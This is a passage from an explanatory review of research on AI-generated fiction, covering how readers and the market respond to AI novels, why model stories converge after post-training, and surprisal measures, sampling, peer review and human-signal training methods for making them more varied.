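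The lower sales don't prove that readers like the books less, because people buy a novel before they read it. Sales therefore depend heavily on the cover, the price and the author's reputation, and someone who publishes dozens of books a year may give little attention to any of these. Customer ratings are more relevant because they usually come after reading. The same paper cites research by Reimers and Waldfogel, which found lower ratings as well as weaker sales for books whose previews contained detectable AI text. The blind tests of short texts would predict the opposite, but the people who rate a book are not a random sample of its readers.

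Undetected AI text could also distort the comparison. If text from fine-tuned models evades detectors as easily at book length as it did in 450-word passages, some of the best AI-written novels may be in the group with no detected AI text. The AI group would then consist mostly of books whose authors did the least to change the model's default prose.

The market study also gives a second sales figure for Coral Hart, the romance author who estimates that she has sold more than a million books. She reportedly sold about 50,000 copies of more than 200 novels in a single year, or at most 250 copies per title. Her later estimate implies an average more than ten times as high.

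According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, the traditional publisher Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found that AI had written most of it. Because the decision followed a finding about how the book was written, it is evidence of what a publisher will accept, not of whether readers enjoyed the novel.

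## Why default model prose is uniform, and what changes it

Researchers usually give four explanations for the sameness of model fiction. Post-training may teach models to write safe and agreeable text, their word choices may be too predictable, writing in one pass may limit them, and people's prompts may be too generic. The evidence is strongest for post-training, though little of it points to safety training in particular.

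### How similar the stories are

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) used more detailed prompts than the simple ones behind the lighthouse stories. They took 44 premises from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, along with two human stories of 200 to 300 words for each. To limit copying, they chose stories posted within 15 minutes of each other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, each wrote two stories for every premise.

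The test determines which of two stories is closer to a reference story in themes, events and outcome. For example, the reference could be one of Claude's stories, and the other two could be Claude's second attempt and a person's story. If Claude didn't repeat itself, its second attempt would be closer about half the time.

People judged 100 of these comparisons, and pairs of judges agreed on 86 percent. For the full set of 53,240, GPT-5 broke each story down into its main components and a program compared them. This method matched the people's choices 82 percent of the time.

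For nearly all the larger models, the second attempt was the closer match to the first 80 to 90 percent of the time. When the reference was a human story, the other human story was the closer match only 30.8 percent of the time, so a person's story was usually closer to a model's version than to another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that the strongest models write a kind of average story, which would be closer to most human stories than those stories are to each other.

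The comparison is a little unfair, because the same model wrote both of its stories while different people wrote the two human stories. A person who answered the same premise twice might also repeat some ideas. But stories by different models also resembled each other. When people were asked whether a model's story was more like one by a different model or one by a person, they chose the other model's story 91 percent of the time. That comparison covered only 28 sets of stories, but the automated method found the same pattern in the full set.

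Generic prompts therefore can't fully explain the uniformity. Even with the longer prompts in StoryScope, the human stories were more unusual than the models' versions. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) describes similar repetition in Chinese fiction by popular Chinese models, which often wrote about a hero who sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs.

One-pass writing explains why models' plots are weak better than it explains why they are alike, because a model that writes in order can still choose a different plot each time. Most of the Reddit writers probably also revised little, and their stories still differed.

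### What post-training removes

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the stage of training at which variety disappears. They used Olmo 3 7B, an open model with a public copy from each stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and calculated how many were effectively different, on a scale from 1 (all the same) to 16 (nothing in common). The base model's stories scored 6.9, and stories from the two main post-trained versions scored about 2.6. An LLM judge preferred the post-trained stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

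After post-training, the stories used more varied wording but became more alike in meaning. In the version trained to reason, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who looked only for repeated phrases would wrongly conclude that post-training had made the stories more diverse.

Some of the lost variety was probably worthless. Thennal D K and Hatzel left this same base model out of their study because its stories were incoherent, and incoherent stories can differ from each other in many ways. In mathematics and programming, where answers are right or wrong, Karouzos and colleagues could separate useful variety from mistakes. They could not do this in fiction, so it is unclear how many good stories post-training removed along with the bad ones.

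The choice of training examples seems to affect variety a lot. The reasoning version first learned to imitate answers from only two other models, which removed 62 percent of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 kinds of task. Another version learned from a wider range of sources and was only 38 percent below the base model after the same stage. It lost another 23 points when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Both versions ended up with a little over a third of the original variety. The comparison is imperfect because the second version started from a copy of the first.

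A third group of models skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks such as mathematics and programming. They kept practically all of the base model's variety in fiction, but their stories beat the base model's only about half the time. No version in this experiment both wrote much better stories and kept all its variety.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of safety training. Elkins hypothesizes that safety training may discourage conflict and transgression in fiction, and that instruction training may reward literal obedience over exploration. Olmo's results fit the simpler explanation that a model trained on a narrow set of answers gives a narrow set of answers.

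### Surprise in professional and model fiction

Another way to study predictability is to measure how surprising each word is. The surprisal of a token is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. In the sentence about the key, "lock" at 90 percent has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and "drawer" at 10 percent has 3.3 bits. Entropy is the surprisal a model expects before it chooses a token. Perplexity turns the average surprisal of a finished text of $n$ tokens into a number of options:

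$$\mathrm{PPL} = 2^{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log_2 p_i}$$

A text with a perplexity of 8 is as hard to predict as a series of choices between eight equally likely tokens.

In February 2026, Sui used these measures to compare 28 open models with professional writers at the same points in the same stories. The stories came from *The New Yorker* and from Tell Me a Story, a collection written in workshops. The method has three steps:

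1. A model reads the story up to the end of a sentence.
2. It writes a continuation with exactly as many tokens as the author's next sentence.
3. The same model calculates the surprisal of both continuations.

Sui repeated this throughout each story, always giving the model all of the author's text up to that point. The table shows how many times as surprising the author's sentences were as the model's, using the median for *New Yorker* stories.

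| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.21 | 3.28 | 3.32 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 2.74 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 2.78 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 | – |

These ratios greatly exaggerate the difference between human and model prose. A model's own sentences tend to be predictable to it because it chose them, and another model's sentences would probably be less predictable. Sui checked this by having Llama 3.1 8B score continuations by four other models. The human sentences still had the highest perplexity, but only by 2 to 16 percent. For *The New Yorker*, it was 22.5, compared with 15.4 to 21.3 for the models.

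Sui relies more on a second measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which shows how much the story so far helps to predict the continuation:

$$\mathrm{PMI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\log P(t_i \mid \text{story}, t_{<i}) - \log P(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right]$$

Here $t_i$ is a token in the continuation and $t_{<i}$ are the continuation tokens before it. A rare word is hard to predict with or without the story, so its rarity largely cancels out. PMI is high when a sentence follows closely from what came before.

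The models' sentences had higher PMI than the authors', and this gap was about a quarter wider in creative writing than in essays or news. The gap also appeared in the independent check, where *New Yorker* sentences scored 1.31 and the models' scored 1.73 to 1.93. But it was only about a fifth to a third of its original size there, so PMI was less resistant to the scoring problem than Sui had hoped.

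The evidence about post-training is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how a model scores human prose. Instruction tuning lowered the surprisal of a model's own continuations in nine of the eleven model families Sui could compare. It rose slightly in the other two, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, so post-training doesn't always make a model more predictable. Reasoning models had wider gaps than their base versions, but not always wider than the instruction-tuned ones. The effect also shrank with size. In OLMo 2, instruction tuning widened the gap by 38 percent in the 7B model and 8 percent in the 32B model, so the effect may be smaller still in the far larger models most people use.

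Surprisal is a weak predictor of quality. Sui scored the passages with a program trained on experts' preferences, and the average correlation between surprisal and quality was 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for the models'. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in quality. In about a third of the comparisons, quality peaked at a high but not extreme level of surprisal. Sui calls the link with quality strong in the paper's conclusion but modest in its appendix, and "modest" fits the numbers better.

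A second comparison found a larger difference. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a study by Ilinykh and colleagues in which people and five models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o, told stories about the same series of film images. Measured with Qwen3-VL, the human stories had a perplexity of 13.6, compared with 3.1 to 4.3 for the models' stories. The human stories were also less predictable under two other scorers. The difference may be larger than in Sui's check because these models wrote whole stories, while Sui's models continued a professional's prose one sentence at a time.

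### Whether surprising prose is less consistent

Contradictions on ConStory-Bench tended to occur where the model's entropy was high, so making its prose less predictable may also lead to more contradictions.

Ideally a model would have that freedom only in some places. In the piano tuner's story, it should have many options for what Ines finds in the locked room, but only one for her age. Raising the temperature makes less likely options more likely in both cases. If a model assigns a probability of 99 percent to the correct age, 41, and 1 percent to 42, a temperature of 2.0 raises the chance of the wrong age to about 9 percent.

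*LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in science-fiction stories of about 300 words. As the temperature rose, an LLM judge scored the stories higher for their scientific ideas and imagined worlds but lower for logic. However, the logic score measures whether the speculation makes sense, not whether two statements conflict.

Sui acknowledges that these measures also can't fully distinguish constructive ambiguity from text that is merely unlikely. A sentence can have low PMI because it takes the story somewhere new or because it ignores the story, and a sudden change in Ines's age could raise surprisal as much as a clever twist.

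The human stories in Lappin's account were less predictable than the models' but scored higher for coherence, at 0.50 compared with 0.32 to 0.45. The coherence score combines measures such as how long characters stay in the story and how the topic changes. Surprise and coherence can therefore go together, at least in short stories. In long fiction, a trade-off is plausible but unproven, because none of these researchers varied a model's predictability and counted the contradictions. A fairly simple test would need only the same prompts at several temperatures and one judge for all the stories.

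### Temperature, prompts and peer review

Changing the temperature did little to make whole stories more varied. Thennal D K and Hatzel tried settings from 0.2 to 1.0 on three versions of OLMo 3 7B. In the version trained only to imitate examples, the share of stories whose closest match was the model's own second attempt fell from 99.2 to 76.9 percent. It hardly changed in the two versions with further post-training. Nucleus sampling had no consistent effect on any version. Elkins thinks higher temperatures helped her early experiments with GPT-2, but points out that more surprising words don't make a plot surprising.

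Thennal D K and Hatzel also tried showing each model all the earlier model stories for a premise and asking for one as different from them as possible. The models repeated themselves less, but their stories were still much closer to each other than to the human ones.

Li, Song and colleagues tested peer review among three copies of a model, each with a persona such as "Humanistic Writer". Each copy wrote a story, criticized the other two stories, and then revised its own without seeing the others' revisions. The copies repeated this process for three rounds. With Llama 3.2 3B, the judge's average score rose from 3.5 to 4.0 out of 5. The stories' distance from a collection of 1,003 classic science-fiction novels also rose, from 0.35 to 0.44.

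Keeping the revisions private was meant to stop the stories from converging, but copies that read each other's new drafts scored almost as well on that measure, at 0.435. The team measured distance from old novels rather than from other model stories, so the method might produce the same unusual story repeatedly. Nine students gave the reviewed stories scores similar to the judge's, but they didn't rate any unreviewed stories for comparison. The process costs about nine times as much as writing a single story.

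### Human writing as a training signal

Training a model on human fiction can change its prose more than adjusting its settings does. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a single author's books removed most of the habits that expert readers disliked, but the experiment didn't test whether one fine-tuned model would write stories that differ from one another.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, measured variety directly. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate 25,000 popular Reddit stories, which made its writing worse. Its stories lost coherence and got stuck in loops. They then used reinforcement learning, with an LLM judge that compared each new story with a human one. In their own method, VARL, a second model also estimated whether a person had written the story. The reward was

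$$R = J \times D$$

where $J$ is 1 if the judge prefers the model's story and 0 if it doesn't, and $D$ is the estimated probability that the story is human. A winning story that looks machine-made might earn 0.1, and one that could pass as human might earn 0.8. The second model keeps learning during training, so a habit that becomes too common starts to give the stories away and lowers their reward. It reads only a description of each story's plot, style and tone, because with the full text it relied heavily on length.

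When the judge supplied the whole reward, more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of the human ones, and about 30 percent were overwritten. With VARL, the stories were more varied and closer to the human ones in features such as genre and pacing. In the final evaluation, which used GPT-5.5 rather than a person as the judge, they won 22 percent of comparisons with human stories, up from 2 percent and slightly behind the judge-only version.

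Damani and colleagues also found that stories from the judge-only version stayed closer to human ones when they strengthened a common reinforcement learning penalty, which keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself. Sui partly blames this penalty for uniform prose, so the result is evidence against that explanation.

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) added a high-reward human story to a model's own attempts at each prompt during reinforcement learning, so the model always had a good example to learn from. In a blind test, people preferred the resulting 9B model to the original Qwen3.5-9B and rated it about the same as a version three times the size. It was trained on stories of up to 4,000 words but kept its quality on requests for up to three times that length. These gains in quality and length don't show that its stories became less alike.

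A person can also supply variety while the model writes. In the co-writing experiments, people's turns were harder to predict than models', and the models readily built on whatever they received. Elkins reports that her group has had the most success with repeated rounds that include a person, because someone then has to plan, evaluate and revise. A story written this way shows what the person and the model can do together, and the model may deserve little of the credit for its originality.

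### Limits of asking and limits of ability

Elkins argues that claims about what a model cannot do may be "claims about elicitation as much as capability". Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, settings and ways of working. She and Jon Chun fine-tuned GPT-2 and GPT-3 on authors such as Faulkner and Borges, adjusted the sampling settings and steered the models during writing. The models produced distinctive voices and, in one project, surprising dirty jokes. Many recent studies instead use a chat interface, default settings and a request such as "Write a 1500 word potential story." Elkins compares the two approaches to a trained jazz musician and a tourist with a phrasebook.

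She acknowledges that her early experiments differ from the recent studies in almost every respect, including the models used, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. But tests on a single model support her view of several limits. GPT-4's film plots became more suspenseful when it planned the turning points first, and newer models revealed their endings later when they had a detailed plan. Specifying another setting in the prompt, such as a bakery, would presumably remove many of the lighthouses. Fine-tuning is a less clear case because it changes the model itself, though it suggests that GPT-4o had already learned much of what it needed.

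Elicitation explains the sameness of plots less well. Even when Thennal D K and Hatzel asked for something as different as possible, the models' outputs stayed similar to each other. Elkins cites a student project in which expert prompts changed which conventions appeared but didn't reliably make the plots seem more diverse. In another, models kept casting Indigenous characters as environmental stewards after the prompt told them to avoid stereotypes. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of writing can't fully restore variety lost in training. This limits what users of a finished model can do, but developers could still reduce the loss by training the model differently.

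Contradictions over the length of a novel are also hard to attribute to the prompt. They remained common even with NstAgent, and Elkins's more creative early experiments never stayed coherent over a long text. But those early experiments used far weaker models than today's, and neither result shows how consistent a novel could be if one of the strongest models of late 2026 revised it several times.
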